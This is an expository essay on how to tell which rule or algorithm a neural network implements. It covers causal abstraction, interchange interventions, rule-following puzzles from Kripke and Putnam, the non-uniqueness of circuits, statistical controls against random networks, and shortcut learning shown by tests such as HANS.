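Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply these ideas to a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether they show the same relation. If the first pair are identical shapes and the second pair are a smiling face and a frowning one, the answer is no, because one pair match and the other pair differ. Let A1 to A4 stand for the four objects, each with the value 0 or 1, and let XNOR be the function that gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. A circuit called M solves the task in the obvious way:

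B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
C = XNOR(B1, B2)

Another circuit, M*, calculates the answer directly from all four inputs:

D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4)), in a single step
C = D2

The two circuits give the same output C on all 16 possible inputs. An intervention can still separate them, as the input (1, 1, 0, 1) shows:

| Circuit | Internal values | Normal output | Intervention | New output |
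|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | B1 = 1, B2 = 0 | 0 | Force B1 to 0 | 1 |
| M* | D1 = 1, D2 = 0 | 0 | Force D1 to 0 | 0 |

D1 always has the value that B1 would have. An observer who recorded the internal values of M* without changing them would correctly conclude that the circuit works out whether the first pair match. But nothing in M* depends on D1, and Geiger and colleagues hold that a state represents something in a task only if the system uses the information the state carries. Matching the variables differently would not help, because M has two internal variables that can each change the output and M* has only one, D2.

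### Matching an algorithm to a network

Comparing an algorithm with a network requires an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the network's internal state stands for which variable of the algorithm. In the simplest case, the map assigns each variable its own group of units and specifies how to read the variable's value from their activations. The groups don't overlap, and some units can be left out. If matching interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects under this map, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

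To state the condition exactly, let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the algorithm, and let τ translate a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. For every intervention that the map covers, it must be true that:

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

On the left-hand side, the examiner intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right-hand side, the examiner translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. Both procedures must produce the same state. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the condition includes the behavioural test, but it also covers changes to internal states.

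Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for which M meets this condition. The network has four inputs, two layers of four units, and an output. The first two units of the first layer calculate max(0, A1 − A2) and max(0, A2 − A1). Both activations are zero if A1 equals A2, and otherwise one is positive. The map can therefore set B1 to 1 if these two activations are equal and 0 if they differ. It sets B2 in the same way from the other two units of that layer, does not use the second layer, and sets C to 1 if the network's output is zero or less.

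On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first two units are both zero and the output is positive, so under the map B1 = 1 and C = 0. If an examiner sets the first unit to 1, B1 becomes 0 under the map. The output then falls to zero, so C becomes 1, just as it does in M when B1 changes to 0.

### Swapping in values from another input

Setting a trained network's activations to arbitrary values may put it in a state that no input would produce, and it is then unclear what the algorithm predicts. Researchers often use interchange interventions instead. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record part of its internal state. Then they run it on another input, called the base, replace the same part with the recorded values, and let the computation continue.

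In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. One hypothesis is that the network first calculates P = X + Y and then adds Z. To test this, an examiner can run the network on 6 + 1 + 5, where P is 7, and copy the activations that supposedly hold P into a run on 2 + 3 + 4. If they do hold P, the network should now answer 7 + 4 = 11. If they hold only X, it should answer 6 + 3 + 4 = 13, and if they play no part in the calculation, it should still answer 9. The swap can therefore distinguish hypotheses that predict the same answer to every ordinary sum.

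Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a variable V and a set of N base-source pairs (b, s), it is:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [output of L on b with V's part taken from s = output of H on b with V taken from s]

The expression in square brackets is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Pîslar and colleagues use this as their measure of faithfulness. It compares only the final outputs, although the full definition of abstraction also requires the intermediate variables to match.

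### Variables spread over many units

In trained networks, one unit often helps to represent several things at once, so copying whole units can change more than the examiner intended. For example, suppose one variable is the sum of two units' activations and another is their difference. The activations are (3, 1) on the base and (7, 1) on the source. To change only the sum, an examiner needs to combine the source's sum, 8, with the base's difference, 2, by setting the units to (5, 3). Neither unit has its new value in either run, so copying whole units can't produce this state.

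Rotating the axes solves the problem. If one plots the two activations on a graph and turns the axes by 45 degrees, the sum and difference lie along the new axes, apart from a constant factor. The examiner can swap one coordinate, leave the other alone and rotate back. In general, if h is a list of activations and R is a matrix that reads off k directions at right angles to one another, the new activations are:

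h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

This removes the base's values along the k directions, puts in the source's values, and leaves everything at right angles to those directions unchanged.

Distributed alignment search learns which directions to use. It carries out many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and gradually adjusts R to reduce the differences, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Because the search is optimized to match the algorithm's predictions, a flexible enough version could produce a match that is only weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm. This is one reason to restrict the search to rotations.

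Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. They report that an earlier study could not find groups of whole units that matched M's variables, but that M fitted the network once the researchers had rotated the activations in a hidden layer.

Pîslar and colleagues used the method to track the addition through the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Up to layer 4, they could locate X, Y and Z separately, so the model had not yet begun to add. By layer 11, only the hypothesis that it had added all three still fitted. The change between these layers was gradual. Of the three possible partial sums, X + Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z while it processes Y.

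### What a score of 80% means

Most of the hypotheses about GPT-2's middle layers fitted only partly. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of the swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. The percentage alone is not enough to decide, whether it is 70% or 80%.

A useless hypothesis can still score 50%. Suppose someone claims that D1 in the circuit M* plays the part of B1. There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose a base and a source. In half of them, B1 has the same value on both inputs, so M predicts that the swap will change nothing. D1 has no effect on the output of M*, so the hypothesis passes only these swaps and scores 50%. On a task like this, a hypothesis could score 80% by passing every swap that should change nothing and only 60% of those that should reverse the output.

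The three-number sums are a stricter test. If the examiner chooses the base and the source at random, X + Y is the same for both only about 7% of the time. Activations that had no effect on the output would score about 7%, so a score of 80% would be much better evidence that the activations held X + Y.

The score also doesn't show where the failures occur. A score of 80% could mean that swaps succeed whenever both inputs belong to a group containing about 89% of the inputs (0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8), and that all other swaps fail. The explanation would then be right for that group. But if the failures were scattered evenly, there might be no inputs for which the explanation was reliable.

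Pîslar and colleagues found a case in which requiring 80% accuracy did almost nothing to show which algorithm a network was using. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". One algorithm works out the part in brackets and then applies the outer "not". Another uses De Morgan's laws to turn the expression into "X or not Y". At layer 10, when they required only 80% accuracy, every hypothesis they compared could cover all 64 inputs, including hypotheses taken from different algorithms. When they required 100%, the single hypotheses they highlight each covered at most half the inputs.

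### Different algorithms for different inputs

They solved this by combining algorithms and using each one only on the inputs where it is faithful. A combined model of the addition task might calculate X + Y first when X is 3 or less, calculate Y + Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and add all three numbers at once when X is larger. On each input, the variables of the unused algorithms stay empty.

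This makes it easy to get a perfect score by claiming very little. The hypothesis that some part of the network holds X + Y + Z and passes it to the output was perfectly accurate at every layer of GPT-2, but it has no intermediate steps, so it is hardly more than a description of the model's behaviour. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. They measure a combined model's strength by the share of inputs that it assigns to something more informative:

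strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model ÷ all inputs)

To assign the inputs, they test each algorithm on every pair of inputs, making the swap in both directions. For each algorithm, they collect the inputs on which it does best, stopping when another would take the average accuracy below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs.

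On the logic task, a combination of two hypotheses covered 75% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, and another combination covered 88%. On addition, combinations were also stronger than single algorithms when the researchers required high accuracy, but not when they required only 80%.

A combined model is a better description than a single algorithm with an unexplained failure rate. But the procedure chooses the groups based on the results, and it returns a list of inputs without a reason why the network should treat them differently, so the list gives no way to predict which algorithm the network will use on a new input. The procedure also scores only swaps between inputs in the same group. To show that GPT-2 switches between algorithms, someone would have to find the part of the network that does the switching and intervene on it.

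An examiner could instead keep the simple algorithm and treat the exceptions as mistakes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that M describes well, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly, but "it compares the two pairs but gets this one wrong" may be the better explanation because it is simpler and may predict more, especially if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

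### What the causal view adds

The causal view is meant to distinguish procedures that give identical outputs, but whether it does depends on how freely an examiner can redescribe the network. With enough freedom, even M* can count as an implementation of M. An examiner can define a new variable as XNOR(D1, D2), which equals B2 whenever the circuit runs normally. To imitate setting B1 to 0, they fix D1 at 0 and replace the mechanism of D2 with one that gives 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the altered M* outputs 1, as M does when B1 is set to 0.

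Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, because it gives the examiner all the control over M* that M describes. They recognise that many people will feel strongly that M* does not really implement M, but they think this feeling is about what makes a good explanation. However, the examiner has supplied much of the missing structure, which is a reason to side with the feeling. D2 did not respond to D1 until the examiner gave it a new mechanism. If such redescriptions were unlimited, almost any network could count as implementing almost any algorithm, and the causal view would lose its advantage.

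Another practical reason to prefer descriptions that stay close to how the network works is that they can help predict its behaviour on new versions of a task. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces, and Geiger and colleagues hypothesise that the child uses M. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, M predicts that they will manage a version with arrows, because the arrows only have to supply new values for A3 and A4. This works only if the state that stands for B2 responds to sameness in general and not just to faces. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of language models in which locating such variables, using only linear translations such as rotations, helped to predict behaviour on task variants where other methods could fail.

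A behaviourist can welcome all of this as a way to make better predictions. But the two views still differ on M and M*, even after all 16 inputs have been tested. Suppose each circuit came with the explanation "I check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results". On the behavioural view, this explanation is equally good for both circuits, but on the causal view, with strict limits on redescription, it is true of M and false of M*. An examiner who can force one internal variable to 0 can tell which circuit they have.

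## The view that there need not be one right rule

Some electronic gates with two inputs output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. An engineer who reads high as 1 and low as 0 will call such a gate an AND gate, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer who reads the voltages the other way round will call it an OR gate, because it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both engineers can predict every voltage and the effect of every change to the wiring, and neither has missed any evidence that the other is wrong.

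On the indeterminacy view, if two rules still fit a network when there is no more evidence to collect, then perhaps both are correct. This need not be a defect in the network or in the research. The circuits M and M* are not an example of this, because although they give the same outputs, an examiner can still tell them apart by intervening on them.

### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus is the best-known argument that complete evidence could leave open which rule someone is following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke's imaginary sceptic lets the speaker remember every past calculation and know every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. If even this speaker can't say what made "plus" mean addition rather than quus, the sceptic concludes that nothing did.

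A speaker's past use of "plus" doesn't settle which rule they meant, because they have never added numbers as large as 57. Replying that they learned a general method, and not just a set of examples, doesn't settle it either. They have applied the words of the method to only finitely many cases too, so a sceptic can reinterpret those words in the same way as "plus".

Dispositions seem more promising, because they cover sums that nobody has asked about. The speaker would answer 125 to 68 + 57, whereas quus gives 5. But some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die, so the sceptic can raise the threshold of quus to those. People are also disposed to make mistakes, as in the encyclopedia's example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions determine meaning, Smith means a strange function for which 28 is correct, and has never made a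 mistake. Kripke also objects that meaning addition determines what someone should answer, while a disposition determines only what they will answer.

In reply to the point about long numbers, the philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objected that it would be the same glass there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With that brain the person would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean they have the potential to become world champion with the brain they have now. Similarly, if a language model accepts only a limited length of text, a version that could read longer sums would be a different network.

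This limit hardly matters to an evaluator, who cares about inputs that the network can receive. Mistakes are a bigger problem. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that wrongly treats one pair of objects as the same. It could be following a simple rule with one error or a complicated rule perfectly. Its weights determine what it will do with that pair, but not what it should do. For people, Jared Warren suggests looking at what they answer when they are clear-headed and nothing is interfering. The encyclopedia's objection is that these conditions might ensure that someone answers with the sum, but not that they meant the sum. The suggestion is even less help with a network that makes the same error every time in normal conditions. Developers can call the output a mistake because they wanted something else, but that makes their intentions the standard.

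### Simplicity depends on the language

Addition seems simpler than quus, which might be a reason to prefer it. Kripke answered that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, while the sceptic doubts that there is such a fact. A second reply is that speakers don't seem to work out what they mean by comparing hypotheses. This reply has little force for networks, because someone examining a network is an outsider who does compare hypotheses. The case for using simplicity is therefore stronger for networks than in Kripke's puzzle.

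The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different problem using two invented words. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before t and green afterwards. Every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". "Grue" sounds more complicated in English because its definition mentions a time, but someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would also have to mention a time to define "green", as grue before t and bleen afterwards.

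The same trick works for addition. Let "flus" be a partner to quus:

x flus y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57
x flus y = x + y, otherwise

In a language whose only basic operations are quus and flus, the definition of addition has an awkward threshold. Addition equals quus when both numbers are less than 57, and flus otherwise.

Mathematics puts a limit on how much the language matters. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that generates it. For any two general-purpose programming languages, these lengths, K₁ and K₂, differ by at most a constant:

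|K₁(rule) − K₂(rule)| ≤ c

The constant c is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, and it is the same for every rule. But the difference in complexity between addition and quus may be much smaller than c, so changing the language can change which of them is simpler.

David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language people use, and that quaddition "is worse by a disjunction". This would make addition the better candidate for what someone means. Boghossian saw no obvious sense of "natural" that applies to both physical properties and mathematical functions.

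For networks, examiners can partly avoid the dispute by asking which rules training tends to produce. They can train many networks on small sums and see how often anything like quus emerges. If it almost never does, they have good reason to expect addition, without having to claim that addition is simpler in every language. This helps them decide between rules that give different outputs on untested inputs, but not between descriptions that agree about everything a network does.

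### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even the causal view leaves far too many candidates. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. A finite-state automaton is a machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving from one state to the next. Take one that alternates between A and B, and compare it with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Changing radiation and gravity ensure that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam called its states during the seven successive minutes s1 to s7, and grouped them:

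a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7
b = s2 or s4 or s6

If a stands for A and b for B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. Grouping the rock's states differently would match it to any other automaton that takes no input, so the rock seems to implement them all.

Chalmers replies that an implementation also has to follow the automaton's rules in circumstances that never arose. Putnam matched the rock to one run of the automaton and left out the rest of its structure. If something had disturbed the rock at 12:03, it might not have gone into state b. And if the automaton has a rule that C leads to D, but C never occurred during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

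Chalmers then shows that this reply isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where it is set. By assigning a different starting state to each dial setting, one can match the object to every automaton without inputs, including the transitions that didn't happen. Automata with inputs are harder to match, but an object that also records its inputs can match every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. If such an object always outputs 0, it would implement a program that tests whether a number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

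He concludes that the automaton needs more structure. Each of its states should be a list of separate values, each value should have its own physical region, and the parts should affect one another as the automaton requires. Very few systems meet this condition for a complicated automaton, and a rock almost certainly doesn't. The simplest alignment maps in causal abstraction are similar, since they give each variable its own group of units. (With maps of unlimited complexity, Putnam's problem returns, and almost any network can match any algorithm.)

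Chalmers's condition is good protection against the conclusion that every system implements every automaton, but it doesn't guarantee that a system implements only one. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that one system can still implement several complex automata at the same time. The gate that computes both AND and OR is a small example.

### How many explanations a small network has

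Researchers who want to explain a network usually start in one of two ways. Some look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour when the rest is switched off, then interpret what it does. Others start with an algorithm and look for activations that match its variables. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested both approaches on networks trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0s and 1s. The networks were small enough for the researchers to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could match one network, and one algorithm could match several places in the network.

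*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem of several circuits with a network that simply outputs its input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Switching off a unit sets it to 0. There are four possible circuits:

| Circuit | Matches normal output | Matches when A is forced to 1 | Matches when B is forced to 1 |
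|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Three of the four circuits reproduce the normal output perfectly. With ten copies instead of two, any circuit with at least one copy would reproduce it, which makes 1,023 circuits.

One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a network that checks whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 might have one internal unit that detects "at least one" and another that detects "both". Its last step could be "at least one and not both" or "the two units differ". These rules agree on every input because "both" is never true when "at least one" is false. An examiner can find out which is right by forcing the units into that impossible combination. But no intervention can show whether a unit's high activation should be read as 1 or 0, since this is only a choice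 of labels.

Finding several algorithms that each seem to explain the same network can be a serious problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task. Each group produced an apparently valid explanation of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed contradicted each other. Finding one algorithm in several places is often less worrying. For example, if a network passes a value unchanged through three layers, an examiner can swap it successfully in any of them.

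A raw count of explanations can exaggerate the problem because it may include relabellings and copies. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations, even among the smallest faithful circuits, and that random networks had explanations too.

### From tiny networks to large ones

Nobody can repeat this enumeration on a large language model, because even 1,000 switchable components have about 10^301 possible subsets. The results for tiny networks prove that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but those results don't show how many explanations of a large model would meet the criteria.

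A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, investigated what affects the number of equivalent circuits. It also used small networks and Boolean tasks, but varied the networks' design and training. Wider layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor of it. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, although the circuits became increasingly redundant. Many of those circuits may have been the same pathway with unnecessary parts attached, in which case their number would overstate how much the explanations disagreed.

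Large models have very wide layers and do complicated things, so these results give little reason to expect unique circuits in them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* provides stronger and more direct evidence about large models than any count in a tiny one. It reports circuits and circuit-like subnetworks in language models that performed a task well but had very little in common, across many standard tests and all the major search methods. One subnetwork had only three connections, none of them individually indispensable. However, this evidence concerns which parts are sufficient for a task, and two different sets of parts could still carry out the same algorithm.

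Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue for the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They claim that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's. This demanding standard rules out the "A only" circuit, in which B is 0 even when the network sets it to 1. But the AND and OR descriptions of the gate both match all its voltages. The ur-explanation may be unique as a record of what happens inside a network even if people can summarise it correctly in several ways.

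### Whether a single answer is needed

On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view, in which the appropriate explanation depends on what people want to do with it. If two explanations serve that purpose equally well, there is no need to choose between them.

A critic can reply that the choice matters when the surviving rules lead to different actions. Suppose the network with two copies of X does something harmful whenever its output is 1. The "A only" and "B only" explanations both predict the normal output perfectly. To prevent the harm, a developer who accepted the first would remove A, and one who accepted the second would remove B. Neither removal would work, because either copy can keep the harmful output going without the other. McGrath and colleagues found something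 similar in language models, where switching off one part may change nothing because other parts compensate. They named this the hydra effect.

I think the pragmatic answer survives this objection in a modified form.

The two explanations support different actions because they predict different results from removing A, which the developer can test on a copy of the network. More generally, if two rules lead people with the same aims to conflicting choices, the rules must predict different results for at least one action. Rules that predict the same result for every possible action can't lead to such a conflict, so the two engineers can safely ignore whether their gate is "really" AND or OR.

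Developers can't try every action or every input, so a rule that has passed their tests may still mislead them later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer every question perfectly. In its example, forcing A and B to 1 leaves only the circuit that contains both. In larger networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions will be enough. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series on competing circuits, reports that counterfactual tests revealed more than observation or intervention alone, but left it unclear which connections belonged to the circuit.

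Which procedure a system implements can also matter for reasons other than prediction. Shagrir points out that if having a mind consists in implementing the right automaton, a system that implements several such automata might have several minds at once. Someone who holds that theory can't treat the choice between automata as a matter of convenience.

### Explanatory virtues as tie-breakers

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler or explains more. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science and apply them to networks. They include unification, which is the ability to connect separate observations, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that were unavailable when someone devised the explanation. Another is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if small changes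 to it can't improve the score

log P(data given E) − k(E)

where k measures complexity. Quus does badly here. Removing its threshold leaves the fit to small sums unchanged and makes the rule simpler, so the score rises. But this assumes a language in which addition is the simpler rule, which is Goodman's problem again.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that different kinds of simplicity can rank explanations differently. One can count the things an explanation mentions, measure the length of its description, or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it. Counting is especially crude because a very complicated component counts the same as a simple one.

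The network with two copies shows that a preference for simplicity can also mislead. The smallest circuits that reproduce its normal output are "A only" and "B only". A and B play identical roles, so a preference that treats them alike gives no basis for choosing between them. Always taking the smallest circuit also rules out "A and B", the only circuit that gives the right answer when an examiner forces A or B to 1. Simplicity is a reasonable guide to what to test first, but fruitfulness is the better tie-breaker because it requires new evidence.

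### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

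The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They should first state which questions it has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one, interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e). An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one with the lowest error, not counting explanations that differ from it only in ways the researchers have agreed to ignore. If even the lowest error is high, none of the explanations they considered is adequate.

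They should also apply the same method to networks that lack the mechanism they are looking for, such as copies with random weights. If they test N random networks, the chance of a score this good without the mechanism is estimated as:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (N + 1)

One experiment tried to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. A simple classifier trained on the activations did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers compared it with classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT, no layer was significantly better. In another test, they predicted the locations of places from a small model's activations for their names. Much of the information was already present in the model's initial representation of the words and survived 12 layers of random processing

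The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the comparison can support a claim as well as undermine one.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand behaved as an ideal circuit should, while those they had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

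*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. Two incompatible explanations can both pass it, and the paper recommends that researchers then report every explanation that still fits instead of picking one. For the network with two copies of X, someone who had seen only its normal outputs should report that either copy would be enough to produce them, and that they don't yet know whether the network uses A, B or both.

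## Whether unusual inputs can separate rules that agree on ordinary ones

An examiner who still has several candidate rules can look for an input on which they disagree. This means writing down the rivals, working out an input for which they predict different outputs, and running the network on it. Sherburn and colleagues' labelling rule "contains the word 'dog'", for example, has at least three versions:

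| String | The word "dog" in lower case | The word "dog" in any case | The lower-case letters "dog", even inside a longer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| pig dog tree lamp rose | True | True | True |
| pig cat tree lamp rose | False | False | False |
| pig DOG tree lamp rose | False | True | False |
| pig dogma tree lamp rose | False | False | True |
| pig dog DOG lamp rose | True | True | True |

An unusual input can separate rules only if they disagree about it. All three versions agree on the first two strings, so more strings like those would not help. The "DOG" string distinguishes the version that ignores case, and the "dogma" string distinguishes the version that looks inside words. The last string is unusual, but all three versions agree on it because it contains "dog" as well as "DOG". If the network labels the "DOG" and "dogma" strings False, the first version remains possible, but so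 does any rule outside the table that also predicts False for both.

### Shortcuts in judging what a sentence implies

The best-known use of this method is on a task where a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second. For instance, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model that understands both sentences will answer yes, but so will one that answers yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second.

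*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes this word-overlap shortcut and two narrower ones. One gives the answer yes if the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, which is wrong for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". The other gives the answer yes if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, which is wrong for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". The usual training data contained few counterexamples to any of them. Out of about 393,000 examples, 2,158 supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 contradicted it.

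McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a model could not succeed by spotting absurd sentences.

They tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, which scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, all four were almost always right where the shortcuts work, and in most cases less than 10% right where the shortcuts fail. Guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero suggests more than confusion. It is what the shortcuts predict. (A model that always answered yes would get the same scores on HANS, but it would do badly on the ordinary test.)

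No single shortcut fits BERT perfectly, though. It was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", but never when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the intended rule than for any particular alternative.

When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But removing one shortcut can introduce another. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences that did not imply their partners, but none that did. BERT then got every example of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had learned to answer no to all passives.

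### Copies with the same test score

The rule a network learns can also depend on random choices made in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same sentence pairs. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer. On the ordinary test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93% of the time on average. On the HANS examples that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

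*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same copies. Researchers grouped the copies by whether a path through well-performing weights connected them, and got almost the same two groups as sorting by success on HANS. This suggests that training had found two kinds of solution, and that the spread in scores was not just noise.

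D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this problem is common. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, which needs no neural network. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

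β − 1/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. If β is 0.5 and D is 5, the rate is 0.3 a day. If β is 0.4 and D is 10, it is also 0.3, so early case counts can't distinguish the two. But by the model's equations, 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 40% in the second. The observation that separates them is a later one.

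D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. They measured the disagreement rate, the probability that two rules give different outputs on an input from a stated source. The rate was about 25% on ordinary photographs and 51% on ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

These figures alone don't prove that the copies had learned different rules, because the copies were right only 26% of the time on ObjectNet, and models that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. The researchers checked whether some copies were consistently better than others. On ObjectNet, the copies' accuracies varied more than random errors would explain (p = 0.002), while on ordinary photographs they did not (p = 0.20). The consistent differences had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points on ObjectNet, but 2.4 points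 on heavily pixelated photographs.

### Rivals that nobody wrote down

HANS worked because its designers guessed which shortcuts to look for. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that examinations for people depend on similar guesses. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the mistake from just one.

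They put this formally. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which classifies every relevant string as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f = f* on all of S implies f = f* everywhere

and no smaller selection from S would do. The guarantee covers only human misunderstandings. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it can pass every question in S and still have the wrong interpretation.

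Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of the concept, and a little over a quarter of the time when asked whether something was an example. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then wrote lines that did not rhyme. A person who gave that explanation would almost certainly have been able to use it, so an examiner used to testing people would have stopped at the definition.

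An examiner can find evidence of a rival rule without being able to name it. If retrained copies of a network give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them departs from the intended rule. If a stated rule is precise enough to write as a program, a computer can also generate inputs, run both the program and the network on them, and keep every mismatch. The examiner can then use the mismatches to try to work out what the network is doing.

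With access to the weights, a computer can calculate which small change to an input would most increase the difference between two outputs, make that change and repeat, instead of searching at random. D'Amour and colleagues show mathematically how selective such a search can be. For a simple type of network, they calculated a small shift that, when added to every input, could triple the error of the trained network it targeted while hardly affecting a second network that was equally accurate on ordinary data.

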